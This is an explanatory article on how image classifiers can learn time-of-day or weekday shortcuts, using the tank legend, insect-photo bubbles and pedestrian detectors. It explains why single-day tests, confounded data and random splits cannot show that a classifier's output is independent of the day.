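# How to test whether an image classifier depends on the time of day or the day of the week

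## How a classifier can learn the day instead of the object

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and outputs a class, such as "tank" or "no tank", or a score for each class. A classifier can do well in its developers' tests while responding to something other than the object, such as the light at the hour when the photographs were taken or small traces of a particular day. It will then fail when the hour or day no longer correlates with the class. Developers can test for this dependence, but the obvious test, scoring the classifier on photographs left out of training, often misses it.

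Nobody writes down rules for what a tank looks like. The developers collect images and give each one a label, the class that they take it to belong to. These labelled images form the training set. Most present-day classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic on the pixel values that contain a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training a computer runs the images through the network, measures how far the outputs lie from the labels, changes the weights slightly so as to shrink the gap, and repeats. For n training images x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, training pushes down the average

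(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the classifier and ℓ, the loss, is a number that grows as the output gets further from the label. When people say that a classifier "learned" something, this is the process they mean.

The training error depends only on the classifier's outputs and the labels, so a classifier that outputs "tank" because of a gun barrel and one that outputs "tank" because the picture is bright have the same training error as long as their outputs agree. Using brightness also lowers the error whenever brightness goes together with the label. The most common loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. With this loss, a classifier that ignores the image and uses only the class frequencies has an average loss of at least H(Y), the entropy of the labels, which measures how uncertain a label is before the picture is seen. A classifier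 that uses some cue C in the image can reduce the average loss to H(Y | C), the uncertainty that remains once C is known. H(Y | C) is smaller than H(Y) unless the cue and the label are statistically independent.

If the classifier already uses the object itself, O, adding the cue, C, can lower the loss further by H(Y | O) − H(Y | O, C). This reduction is close to zero for a tank in plain view, because the object is enough to determine the label, but it can be large for a tank half hidden behind trees. A cue like brightness therefore lowers the loss most in pictures where the object is hard to make out.

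A network with enough weights can also reduce its training error by memorising individual images, so developers set some labelled images aside as a test set and measure accuracy, the share of correct outputs, on those. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Mitchell in *Machine Learning*, a series of interviews on the history of the field, that researchers around 1980 had no settled idea of a separate test set. Pat Langley and a group at Irvine later pressed for one so that published accuracies would be unbiased. A test set reveals memorising, but it reveals reliance on a cue like brightness only if brightness no longer predicts the label in the test images. It usually still does when the training and test images come from the same collection of photographs.

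### The tank detector

The standard illustration is a story about an army that wanted to find camouflaged tanks. In Fraser's (1998) version, researchers took 100 photographs of tanks behind trees and 100 of trees alone, locked half of each group in a vault, and trained a neural network on the rest. To check that the network had not merely memorised its pictures, they tested it on the ones in the vault, and it got every one right. The Pentagon then commissioned a new set of photographs, and the network's results on these were random. Someone later noticed that all the original pictures with tanks had been taken on a cloudy day and all those without tanks on a sunny one.

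The weather in this story is a context variable, a circumstance of the photograph that does not define its class. Hour, weekday, camera and place are others. Weather and label are confounded in the 200 photographs, meaning that they occur together, so the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other. The colour of the sky is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but is not what the classifier is meant to recognise. The distinction between context variable and shortcut matters because a network that receives only pixels can depend on the weather or the time only through something visible in the picture, and one context variable can leave many visible traces.

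Blay Whitby tells a version of the story involving the time of day in his 2012 beginner's guide to artificial intelligence. The photographer takes pictures in the morning, while the army drives its tanks around the range, and returns after lunch to photograph the same views without tanks. The network then separates the two sets by the angle of the shadows. Here the time of day is the context variable and the shadows are the shortcut.

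This probably never happened. Whitby himself calls the story an urban myth. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected many tellings and found no primary source for any of them. The citations lead only to other retellings, often Hubert Dreyfus's from the early 1990s. Nearly every detail varies between tellings. The photographs are taken from the ground, the air or a satellite, and the tanks are in sun in some tellings and under cloud in others. In Marvin Minsky's version, the difference was not the weather but how the two rolls of film had been developed. In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman noticed that Dreyfus called the episode a "legend" in a 1992 article but repeated it almost word for word without that qualification in a book from the same year. Kaufman also found it odd that nobody who had worked on such a project had come forward to set the record straight.

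The tank story may be based on a real event. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described it in an email to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who posted the email in the comments under *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where someone presented a "random net" that could detect tanks in a picture of a field. After the talk, he stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, and suggested that the net had only learned to distinguish bright from dim. He does not claim that anybody checked, and Branwen guesses that people who retold the story turned his suggestion into a fact.

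Branwen also has a candidate for the talk, though it is a conjecture because Fredkin names no speaker. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall of Philco-Ford built a layered classifier to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and they published a paper on it in 1964. Branwen found no failure in that paper. In 1991, Kanal wrote that the method had worked well enough for the sponsoring Army agency to classify the final reports. That secrecy explains why nobody published a rebuttal, but it would also have hidden a failure.

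The better evidence against Fredkin's suggestion is that Kanal and Randall's group put their images through a Laplacian, an operation that replaces each pixel by its difference from the pixels around it. Adding the same amount of light to every pixel leaves those differences unchanged, and an earlier report from the project, from 1962, lists the removal of absolute brightness as an effect of the step. Fredkin's suggestion, taken literally, is therefore unlikely to hold for this system. The weather could still have affected the results, because sunshine also produces sharp-edged shadows, and a Laplacian brings out edges. On that point we have to rely on Branwen's impression that the photographs in the paper had similar, possibly controlled, lighting.

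### Bubbles in the alcohol

Branwen quotes Dietterich describing a mistake of his own, which is a better example than the tanks because the account is first-hand. Dietterich's group wanted a classifier for 54 classes of insects. They had put the identified specimens in vials and the vials in boxes, one class to a box. Student workers photographed one box at a time, and so one class at a time. The insects lay in alcohol, which formed different bubbles on different days.

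The resulting classifier was surprisingly good. Then a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect a classifier's output, showed that the classifier relied on the bubble patterns and ignored the specimens.

Oregon State University's *Insect Identification for Environmental Monitoring and Ecological Science* describes how the project photographed stoneflies. Each specimen went into a well of alcohol solution, a pump moved it along a plastic tube to the microscope, and a jet from the side spun it until it settled and the camera took its picture. Such an apparatus could plausibly leave slightly different traces in the images on a Monday and a Thursday, such as bubbles, which probably nobody would think to control for beforehand.

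In the terms introduced above, the day of photography was the context variable, the bubble pattern was the shortcut, and the order of the boxes confounded day with class. That order was a reasonable way to organise the work, but it created a link between species and date that does not exist in nature. The same can happen with weekdays wherever a laboratory, clinic or factory handles one kind of item on a fixed day of the week.

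Dietterich's account is short and informal and gives no accuracy before or after the discovery, so it is evidence that the fault occurs but not of how much it reduces accuracy. His lesson is "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". If the students had drawn the vials in random order, each day would have included a mixture of classes, and a bubble pattern typical of that day would have given almost no information about the label. The same shuffle would have dealt with a lamp that dimmed over the weeks or a student who focused the microscope differently, even if nobody had thought of them. With only a handful of days, though, chance alone can leave some classes bunched together. The shuffle also has to come before the photography, because reordering the finished images, or splitting them at random into training and test sets, leaves every insect with the bubbles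 from the day it was photographed.

### Whether a modern network would make the mistake

Branwen thinks the literal tank failure, in which a network classifies images by their average brightness, is now unlikely. The argument concerns the convolutional networks that were standard around 2017, which slide small filters across the image, but much of it also applies to how classifiers have usually been trained since.

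Developers commonly standardise pixel values before training by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If both are calculated from the image itself, a brighter copy of a picture becomes identical to the original, which removes overall brightness as a cue. Developers also use data augmentation, which means training on copies of each image that have been shifted, cropped, mirrored, tinted, brightened or darkened but keep the original label. When bright and dark copies of the same tank are both labelled "tank", brightness predicts the label less well, so relying on it lowers the training error less. Convolutional filters also respond readily to edges and small shapes, which favours learning the tank over the average light level.

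People with only 200 photographs rarely train a network from scratch. They usually take one pretrained on a large collection, such as ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 classes, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own photographs. The large collection comes from many photographers, places and cameras, so no single shortcut works across all of it, and the network starts the small task with filters that already detect real structure. Branwen expects that the usual diagnostics, including heatmaps, would catch most of the shortcuts the network still learned.

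This is a fairly convincing argument about average brightness, with one reservation about the first step. Many image pipelines compute μ and σ once for the whole dataset and use those two values to shift and rescale every picture, so a sunny picture stays brighter than a cloudy one.

The argument is much weaker for days and hours in general, because augmentation protects only against the changes that somebody thought to include. Brightening or darkening an image doesn't change the length of a shadow. Mirroring might blur the difference between morning shadows on the left and afternoon shadows on the right, but only by luck, since nobody mirrors images for that purpose. Bubbles are an even bigger problem because they are small shapes with crisp edges, which convolutional filters detect well.

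One of the real cases Branwen lists is evidence against relying on pretraining as a safeguard. In a 2017 competition to classify fish in photographs from fishing boats, Gidi Shperber fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet. It seemed to solve the problem almost at once but then failed on the competition's validation images, because the boat in the picture had been enough to predict the fish. Branwen would answer that the organisers' separate images caught the error, and that such errors usually come to light. Even if few of them survive to deployment, a pretrained network can still make them.

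Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, set out to reproduce the tank story. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that OpenAI had pretrained on a very large number of images paired with text, on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. When they ranked 30 of the training images by how strongly the classifier scored them as tanks, the tanks and the empty forests separated perfectly. They then ranked 30 randomly chosen images from a similar set in which brightness was less closely correlated with the label. The two groups no longer separated, and more of the images at the high-scoring end lacked a tank than showed one. The company also reported that its own method could recover a second classifier from the same biased data, one that detected the tanks themselves, but it left the technical details to a later paper.

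This is the closest thing to a direct reply to Branwen, and it shows that pretraining on a huge and varied collection does not by itself prevent the failure. People mention sunsets, night and snow in captions, so a model pretrained on captions probably has features for light and weather, and fine-tuning favours whichever features predict the labels. Google DeepMind (2025) has since reported that many vision models, including image classifiers, organise images in ways that differ systematically from people's. That work did not concern light or dates, but it gives no reason to expect that pretraining will supply a human sense of what matters in a picture.

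The demonstration provides little quantitative evidence, however. Readers can judge the fault only from the two rows of 30 images, because Leask and colleagues give no accuracy on either set and do not state how many images they trained on. They built the data to produce the failure, so the result does not show how often it arises by accident. They also infer from how the classifier sorted the pictures that it used brightness, but bright tank photographs may differ from dark forest photographs in other ways, such as open ground or visible sky. They do not mention whether they brightened and darkened the images during training, the step that Branwen's argument about brightness relies on most. Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same photographs, once with that step and once without, would show how much it protects against the fault.

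## What it means for an output to depend on the time or the day

A trained image classifier's output can depend on the time of day or the day of the week because the time affects which pixels reach the classifier and sometimes affects the software around it. The classifier itself computes its output Ŷ = f(X) only from the pixels X of an image, so the same file gives the same output at any time unless somebody changes the classifier's weights.

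### How the time reaches the output

Darkness can hide the object. At night, a pedestrian in a dark coat may differ from the background by only a few pixel values, less than the camera's random noise. A detector then makes more mistakes even if it doesn't use darkness as evidence for anything, and adding light may reduce those mistakes more than improving the training set.

The time can also add visible cues that correlate with the label, such as long shadows, lit windows or a crowd on the pavement. The classifier may then use them as evidence for a class, as the network in the tank story used the sky. The two effects can reinforce each other, since these cues help most when the object is hard to make out.

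The time can affect a classifier's output even when the scene doesn't change. Many wildlife and security cameras print the date and hour in a strip at the edge of the picture, which puts the time in the pixels. Software can also pass a file's metadata, the details that the camera stores along with the picture, to the model as a second input M. The function is then f(X, M), and identical pictures with different metadata can give different outputs. Using metadata as an input is ordinary in some fields. *GT-Loc* (Shatwell, Dave and colleagues, 2025) lists several earlier models that estimate the time of a photograph from its GPS position as well as its pixels. A developer can check for these effects by covering the strip, deleting the metadata and seeing whether the outputs change.

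If the classifier runs on another company's servers, the function itself may change between calls. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such an effect in a language model. From August to October 2025, they sent the same physics question to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours and scored 6,930 answers. Using Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular cycles, they attributed about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly rhythms, with a swing of about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suspect that the provider saves computation at busy hours, for instance by sending requests to a compressed copy of the model, but they did not test this.

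However, their figures are hard to distinguish from chance. They tested nearly 90 cycle lengths, each against its own 5% threshold. About four would pass if nothing varied with the time, and six did. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so random sampling alone would give averages of ten answers a variance of about 0.26²/10 ≈ 0.0068. Tschisgale and Wulff report the strengths of the six cycles and attribute 20% of the total variance to them, which implies a total of about 0.0069. Sampling could therefore account for nearly all of the variance. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) describes a smaller check on GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend. Replies came faster at the weekend, but average results stayed fairly stable.

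The same check is much easier for an image classifier than for a language model, whose choice of words is usually partly random. A classifier normally gives the same scores for the same file, apart from rounding, so anyone who uses a hosted classifier can submit the same files at different hours. If the scores change noticeably, the cause lies in the service.

### Four claims about independence

Let Y be the label and Z a context variable, such as the hour or the weekday. The claim that a classifier "does not depend on the day" could mean any of four things.

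The simplest is that the output is statistically independent of the context variable, written Ŷ ⊥ Z. The classifier outputs each class equally often whatever the context:

P(Ŷ = ŷ | Z = z) is the same for all z.

Independence given the label, written Ŷ ⊥ Z | Y, compares only images of the same class:

P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y, Z = z) is the same for all z, for every class y.

The output of a "yes" or "no" detector does not depend on the time or the day if its hit rate and false-alarm rate stay constant. The hit rate is the share of images containing the object for which the detector outputs "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of images without the object for which it does. If the classifier outputs a score, the whole distribution of scores has to stay the same. This condition is stricter because scores can shift without any of them crossing the threshold for "yes".

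Equal accuracy is a claim about the share of correct outputs:

P(Ŷ = Y | Z = z) is the same for all z.

Counterfactual invariance concerns single scenes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write X(z) for the input that would have occurred if the context had been z and all else had stayed fixed. A classifier is counterfactually invariant to Z if

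f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

apart from exceptions with probability zero. The other three claims are about proportions in a collection of images, so anyone with labels and timestamps can estimate them by counting. Counting can't settle this one, because a camera records a given moment under only one value of Z.

The weekday affects a photograph only through what people do on that day, such as commuting, putting up market stalls or opening a particular box of insects. With all else fixed, changing the hour still moves the sun, but a Tuesday looks exactly like a Sunday. So before asking whether an output would have been the same on another day, we have to decide which of these things would change with the day. For a pedestrian detector, it makes sense to keep the people in front of the camera fixed and let the light, the traffic and the camera settings vary.

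### A pedestrian detector

Suppose a detector is meant to output "yes" when an image from a street-crossing camera contains a pedestrian and "no" when it doesn't. Pedestrians appear in 60% of weekday images and 20% of weekend images. A detector that makes no mistakes outputs "yes" at those same rates, so its output depends on the day. It does not depend on the day given the label (whether the image contains a pedestrian), because the label alone determines the output.

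Making this detector's output independent of the day would add errors. The share of "yes" outputs can differ from the true share of pedestrians by at most the error rate, so the weekday and weekend error rates would have to add up to at least 40 percentage points. Ŷ ⊥ Z is therefore a poor goal when the class is more common on some days. It also doesn't guarantee a good detector. Suppose half the images contain a pedestrian at every hour, and the hit and false-alarm rates are 90% and 10% by day but 70% and 30% at night. The detector outputs "yes" for half the images both by day and at night, but its accuracy falls from 90% to 70% at night.

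Accuracy by day can also hide a difference. Suppose again that half the images contain a pedestrian on every day. On weekdays the hit rate is 95% and the false-alarm rate is 15%, so the accuracy is (95 + 85)/2 = 90%. At weekends the rates are 85% and 5%, so the accuracy is (85 + 95)/2 = 90%. But the detector outputs "yes" for 55% of weekday images and 45% of weekend images. In 1,000 images with 500 pedestrians, it misses 25 pedestrians on weekdays and 75 at weekends. If a missed pedestrian is worse than a false alarm, the detector performs worse at weekends despite the equal accuracy.

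Accuracy can also differ between days solely because the class mix changes. Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 15% on every day, so that its output is independent of the day given the label. If 60% of weekday images contain pedestrians, its weekday accuracy is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 85 = 91%. If 20% of weekend images do, its weekend accuracy is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 85 = 87%. Accuracy is lower at the weekend because a larger share of the images have no pedestrians, and the detector makes more errors on those images.

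None of these rates shows whether the output for a particular scene depends on the hour. For example, a detector might be tested on 1,000 scenes with a pedestrian and 1,000 without, each photographed at noon and again in evening light. At noon it has 900 hits and 100 false alarms. The evening light turns 50 of the hits into misses and 50 of the misses into hits. It also removes 50 of the false alarms and creates 50 new ones. The hit rate, false-alarm rate and accuracy are the same at both hours, but the output changes for 200 of the 2,000 scenes. The flip rate, the share of scenes whose predicted class changes with the context, is 10%.

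This matters to the 50 pedestrians whom the detector would have found at noon. It also matters if the mix of scenes changes. For example, evening light might help the detector find people in pale clothes but make it miss more people in dark ones. In winter, when more people wear dark coats, the two effects would no longer cancel out, and the hit rate would depend on the hour. Measuring the flip rate directly requires pictures of the same scene in both contexts.

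### What statistical independence can and cannot establish

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of statistical independences limits how often individual outputs change when the context changes. Their extreme example works like two coin tosses. One toss decides the context, the other decides a hidden property of the scene, and the output is "yes" exactly when the two results differ. The output is "yes" half the time in either context, so it is independent of the context, but changing the context reverses every output.

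Accuracy limits the flip rate, as long as the context doesn't change the correct label. An output can flip only if it is wrong in at least one of the two contexts, so the flip rate is at most the sum of the two error rates. In the evening example, both error rates are 10%, so the flip rate could have been anything from 0 to 20%. A detector with 99% accuracy at both hours could flip on at most 2% of scenes, provided both figures refer to the same kind of scenes.

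In the other direction, counterfactual invariance does imply some statistical independence, but which kind depends on the causal structure. Veitch and colleagues distinguish two structures. In the anti-causal one, the label causes the features. For example, a pedestrian standing in the street makes certain pixels dark. A counterfactually invariant detector can use only the part of the image that the context does not affect. If that part is related to the day only through the presence of a pedestrian, it contains no further information about the day once the label is known, so Ŷ ⊥ Z | Y.

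In the causal structure, the features cause the label. Veitch and colleagues give the example of product reviews, where the text influences how many readers vote the review helpful. A comparable image task would be to predict how many viewers will like a photograph. If context and label are associated because of a common cause, and nobody selected the images based on both, invariance implies Ŷ ⊥ Z instead. If the association comes from selection, the condition is again Ŷ ⊥ Z | Y, but only if the image contains no information about the label beyond what the context and the part of the image unaffected by the context provide.

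The choice matters because the two conditions generally cannot both hold when context and label are associated, as the perfect pedestrian detector shows. The same conflict appears in work on fairness, where Z is a person's sex or race, Ŷ ⊥ Z is called demographic parity, and Ŷ ⊥ Z | Y is called equalized odds. Object recognition usually fits the anti-causal structure, so independence given the label is the natural condition to test on images already collected.

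A detector can fail such a test without reacting to the day. Suppose most weekday pedestrians are commuters, many weekend pedestrians are small children, and the detector tends to miss small children at any time. Its hit rate falls at weekends, although its output for any given scene would be the same on every day. Fawkes and Evans allow for this by requiring an invariant output to be independent of the context given a valid adjustment set, meaning a set of variables that accounts for every non-causal link between the context and the output. Here the set has to include the pedestrian's height as well as the label.

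Exact invariance is also a very high standard. Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those that use nothing the context affects. Daylight affects nearly every pixel of an outdoor picture, so a classifier exactly invariant to the hour would have to give the same output for every image. There are exceptions, such as the Laplacian in Kanal and Randall's tank classifier, which cancels evenly added light. Real shadows and street lamps are less regular, so a small flip rate is the realistic aim for them.

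### What a network encodes and what it uses

A network can contain information about the hour even if its output doesn't depend on the hour. Most classifiers turn the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute the class scores from it. To find out whether the embedding encodes the hour, researchers train a second, usually small model, called a probe, to predict the hour from the embedding. If the probe does better than chance, the embedding contains information about the hour.

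Even if an embedding contains information about the time of day, the classifier's output may not depend on it. Suppose the score for "pedestrian" is w · h, where h is the embedding and w is a list of weights. If evening light shifts the embedding by δ, the score changes by w · δ. This is zero when δ is perpendicular to w, even if a probe can easily detect the shift. A probe can therefore show that the information is available to the final step, but checking whether that step uses it requires looking at the outputs.

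Photographs contain a fair amount of information about when they were taken. In *What Time Tells Us?*, Lin, Hu and Jiao (2025) cleaned up a collection of about 131,000 social media photographs and trained a model to predict the hour from CLIP's image embedding. It chose the right hour out of 24 for 20.6% of the test photographs, with a mean error of about 172 minutes. On pictures from 53 outdoor webcams that it had not seen in training, it was right for 13.55%, with a mean error of about 188 minutes. Guessing evenly among the 24 hours would be right for about 4%. The webcam result is the fairer one to compare with that figure, because people take few photographs before dawn and a model can improve its score on social media pictures by avoiding those hours. Many of the model's errors were between hours on either side of midday, which look alike.

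Shatwell and colleagues also built on CLIP. On webcams their model had not seen, its mean error was 2.72 hours for the time of day and 1.40 months for the time of year. The month result is more impressive, because random guesses would be off by three months on average. Random guesses around the clock would be off by six hours, but the researchers removed night-time and indoor images, where artificial light makes the time hard to tell. If the remaining images were spread evenly over a twelve-hour day, always guessing noon would give a mean error of only three hours. The model predicts the hour from brightness, hue and shadows. Neither it nor the model by Lin and colleagues tries to predict the weekday, which has no characteristic lighting.

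Cameras also leave traces in images, and these can act as a proxy for the day if a site replaces its camera or changes its settings on a certain date. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 pretrained networks. They trained probes to distinguish nine camera manufacturers, masking the central 95% of each image to limit clues from its subject and using different photographers for the training and test sets. Accuracy exceeded 20% for every network pretrained on images and text, and 30% for some, compared with 11.11% by chance. Image-processing settings were much easier to identify. For some networks, probes identified the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with over 80% accuracy, although such changes can be invisible to people.

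A probe can also succeed because the class is correlated with the day. Suppose the network at the crossing encoded only whether there was a pedestrian. With equal numbers of weekday and weekend images, a probe that answered "weekday" whenever there was a pedestrian and "weekend" otherwise would be right for 60% of the weekday images and 80% of the weekend ones, or 70% overall. The probe's success is evidence of traces of the day itself only if the probe also works within each class.

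Ramos and colleagues then tested whether the networks use information about the camera. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each network was given one picture and had to compare embeddings to find the other picture of the same thing among pictures of different things. The networks did worse when the pictures of different things came from the same type of camera as the given picture than when they came from the other type, and a network that had been nearly perfect could fall below 85%. Some pictures of different things had more similar embeddings than the two pictures of the same thing, because they came from the same type of camera.

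The researchers also classified images by the labels of their nearest neighbours. Accuracy changed considerably for some networks when JPEG compression was correlated with the class, but it typically dropped only slightly when compression levels were assigned at random. These tests compare embeddings directly, without a final step trained for the task, so they don't show how much a finished classifier would use the same traces. Training might teach it to ignore them, or to rely on them if they predict the label. Networks trained with heavy augmentation were the least affected, and when the researchers trained an image-and-text network with and without augmentation, the augmented version encoded less about the camera and the processing.

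### When the context is legitimate evidence

Using the time or the day can make a classifier more accurate. Suppose a blurred shape appears equally often in images with and without pedestrians, so it is no evidence either way. The best estimate of the chance that a pedestrian is present is then the base rate, 60% on a weekday and 20% at a weekend. If equally many of these images come from weekdays and weekends, 40% of them contain pedestrians, so a detector that ignores the day should output "no" for all of them and will be wrong 40% of the time. A detector that outputs "yes" on weekdays and "no" at weekends will be wrong for 40% of the weekday images and 20% of the weekend images, or 30% overall.

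That gain lasts only as long as the association does. A detector that gets the weekday from a timestamp will treat a public holiday on a Monday like any other Monday. If pedestrians are in only 20% of the images that day, it will still output "yes" for every blurred shape and be wrong 80% of the time. A detector that used commuter traffic as its cue might do better on the holiday, because the traffic would be missing too.

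There is some evidence that the information can be useful. Lin and colleagues added the features from their time model to a network that classifies scenes in films, and accuracy rose from 48.83% to 56.53%. Adding ordinary CLIP features instead raised it to 52.92%. The improvement over CLIP may come from the time of day, since people use bedrooms and offices at different hours, but training on timestamps could also have improved the features in other ways.

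Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, trained classifiers to detect 171 kinds of objects and surroundings in everyday photographs and picked out images with misleading contexts, such as the inside of an aeroplane with no sky in view, or a dinner table without a bowl. For nearly all the classes, the average loss was higher on these images than on others with the same label. Some of these images may be difficult for other reasons, since an aeroplane looks very different from the inside, so reliance on context may not explain all of the increase.

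Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide which associations are "spurious", because that depends on what the predictions are for. They give one argument for invariance, which applies in the anti-causal case. If the association between context and label changes but the causal relationships and class frequencies stay the same, the invariant classifier with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution remains the best invariant classifier. But a classifier that uses the context may do better than the best invariant one for as long as the association holds.

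A case from dermatology shows why the purpose matters. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) used three image sets of 130 lesions each to study how these marks affected a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The marks raised the network's melanoma scores, and it classified more benign moles as melanomas, as Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019) reported.

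The ink looks like a shortcut, because it has nothing to do with the biology of the mole, and a clinic that marks every mole before photographing it would get many false alarms. But the ink may also carry real information, because a doctor put it there for a reason. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a later study of a different network, mentions the theoretical risk that doctors outline the more suspicious-looking lesions. A network that uses the ink might make fewer errors on average in a clinic where doctors mark only those lesions.

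The false alarms fit both readings, since even a cue that is usually right will mislead when a marked mole is benign. Choosing between them requires knowing how often marked and unmarked moles were melanomas in the network's training images and in the clinics that use it. But even if the ink predicts melanoma, it is poor evidence for a second opinion. Suppose that one mole in ten is a melanoma and that doctors are four times as likely to mark a melanoma as a benign mole. The ink then raises the odds of melanoma from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. If the network's score only reflects the ink and the doctor treats it as fresh evidence, the doctor counts the same suspicion twice, multiplying the odds by four again to get 16:9, or 64%.

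A weekday can reflect a human judgement in the same way. If a clinic sees its urgent referrals on Thursdays, any trace of Thursday in the images, such as a different camera or room light, will predict serious disease. A classifier that used this trace might help a manager estimate how many beds the ward will need, but it would mislead a doctor who wanted to know what the image itself shows about the patient.

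## Why a test on a single day cannot show independence

Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector test it on one Monday, using 5,000 images with a pedestrian and 5,000 without. The detector finds 95% of the pedestrians and gives a false alarm on 5% of the images without one. These results do not show that the detector's output is independent of the day, and neither would another million images from the same Monday.

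### A variable that does not vary

The argument has three premises:

1. The output is independent of the weekday given the label only if the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are the same on every weekday.
2. Images from one Monday give estimates of the two rates for that Monday and for no other day.
3. The rates on one day put no limit on the rates on other days.

Monday's results therefore fit independence and every kind of dependence equally well. The hit rate on Saturday might be 95% or 40%, and Monday's images would look the same.

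Premise 3 is the only one open to dispute. It holds as long as something in the pictures differs between Monday and Saturday, because then for any detector f there is a possible detector g that gives the same outputs as f on Monday's images and different outputs on Saturday's. Training on Dietterich's insect photographs, in which the bubbles differed from day to day, unintentionally produced something like g. A developer who already knew that Monday and Saturday images look alike could reject the premise, but could not have learned that from Monday's test.

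A formal test of independence does not catch the problem. Two variables are independent if the probability of any pair of values is the product of their separate probabilities. When every image comes from a Monday, P(Z = Monday) = 1, so

P(Ŷ = ŷ, Z = Monday) = P(Ŷ = ŷ) = P(Ŷ = ŷ) × P(Z = Monday),

and the definition holds exactly, whatever the detector does. A permutation test shuffles the days among the images many times and counts how often the shuffled data show at least as strong an association as the real data. With only Mondays to shuffle, nothing changes, and the p-value is 1, the most favourable result possible. A correlation coefficient at least fails visibly, because its formula divides by the standard deviation of the day, which is zero. De Mesquita and Fowler (2021), in *Thinking Clearly with Data*, give one chapter of their textbook the title "Correlation Requires Variation".

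A test that runs for 24 hours can reveal that the detector misses people at night, but a test can only reveal differences among the hours it covers. O'Reilly's *Causality and data science* warns that a restricted range can hide a real relationship. A test from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., in steady light, could easily miss a dependence on the hour that would be obvious at dusk.

Bayes' theorem also shows that a test on a single day cannot establish independence. Under the theorem, the odds between two hypotheses after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Suppose the first hypothesis is that the detector uses the object on every day, and the second is that it does so only on days like the day of the test. Monday's results are equally probable under both, so the ratio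 is 1. Someone who thought the first hypothesis four times as likely as the second before the test should still think so afterwards.

A good score can still make it reasonable to be more confident that the detector works every day. Suppose that before the test a developer gives a 40% chance to "uses the object", 10% to "uses the object only on days like that Monday" and 50% to "doesn't work at all". The good score practically eliminates the last possibility, and the other two double to 80% and 20%. The philosopher Elliott Sober gives the general rule in *No Model, No Inference*. When two hypotheses both imply an observation that was not certain beforehand, the observation makes both of them more probable but leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged.

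### Two days, one for each class

Adding a second day doesn't help if each class is photographed on its own day, as in the tank story. In Fraser's version, a classifier that outputs "tank" for every dark picture would get all 100 held-out photographs right. The weather and the label are completely confounded, or aliased, so no analysis of these photographs can separate them.

To separate them, the developers have to add the two missing combinations, 50 tanks in sunshine and 50 empty scenes under cloud:

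| Test photographs | Number | Correct if the classifier uses the tank | Correct if it uses brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, cloudy (held out) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| No tank, sunny (held out) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Tank, sunny (new) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| No tank, cloudy (new) | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The brightness rule scores 0% on the new photographs and 50% overall. A coin flip would also score about 50% overall, which may be why the Pentagon's results in the story looked random. The four cells are worth reporting separately because they distinguish the rule from a coin flip, which would be right about half the time in each cell.

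Most real classifiers would use a bit of both cues, and a little algebra shows what each set of photographs reveals about the mixture. Suppose the classifier outputs "tank" when its score is above zero. Let T be 1 for a photograph with a tank and −1 for one without, and let C be 1 for cloud and −1 for sun. Suppose the average score in each cell is

aT + bC,

where a is the effect of the tank and b the effect of the weather. In the original photographs C always equals T, so the average score is (a + b)T. If a + b comes out as 2, the classifier might have a = 2 and b = 0, or a = 0 and b = 2. In the new photographs C = −T, and the average score is (a − b)T. If a − b comes out as 1, then a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, and the classifier uses mainly the tank but also the weather.

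The same problem occurs in industrial experiments. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an example with four runs of a chemical process, two at 250° with 1.0% catalyst and two at 200° with 1.5%. The estimated effect of temperature is the difference in average yield, and so is the estimated effect of the catalyst. Repeating the two combinations a thousand times would make that number more precise without showing which effect it measures. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, explains that engineers sometimes accept aliasing to save runs. They then estimate the sum of two effects and have to assume that one of them is small.

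### Why a random split doesn't help

A random split of the 200 tank photographs cannot expose the brightness rule, because C = T in every photograph and so in both halves of any split. Cross-validation, which divides the data into several parts and uses each in turn as the test set, fails for the same reason.

A data-mining lecture from Carnegie Mellon University describes a case from an unpublished student project. Pathologists had photographed healthy and diseased tissue under the microscope in separate batches, with the light coming from the left for all the healthy samples and from the right for all the diseased ones. The classifier did extremely well in cross-validation but failed on new data because it had learned which side the light came from.

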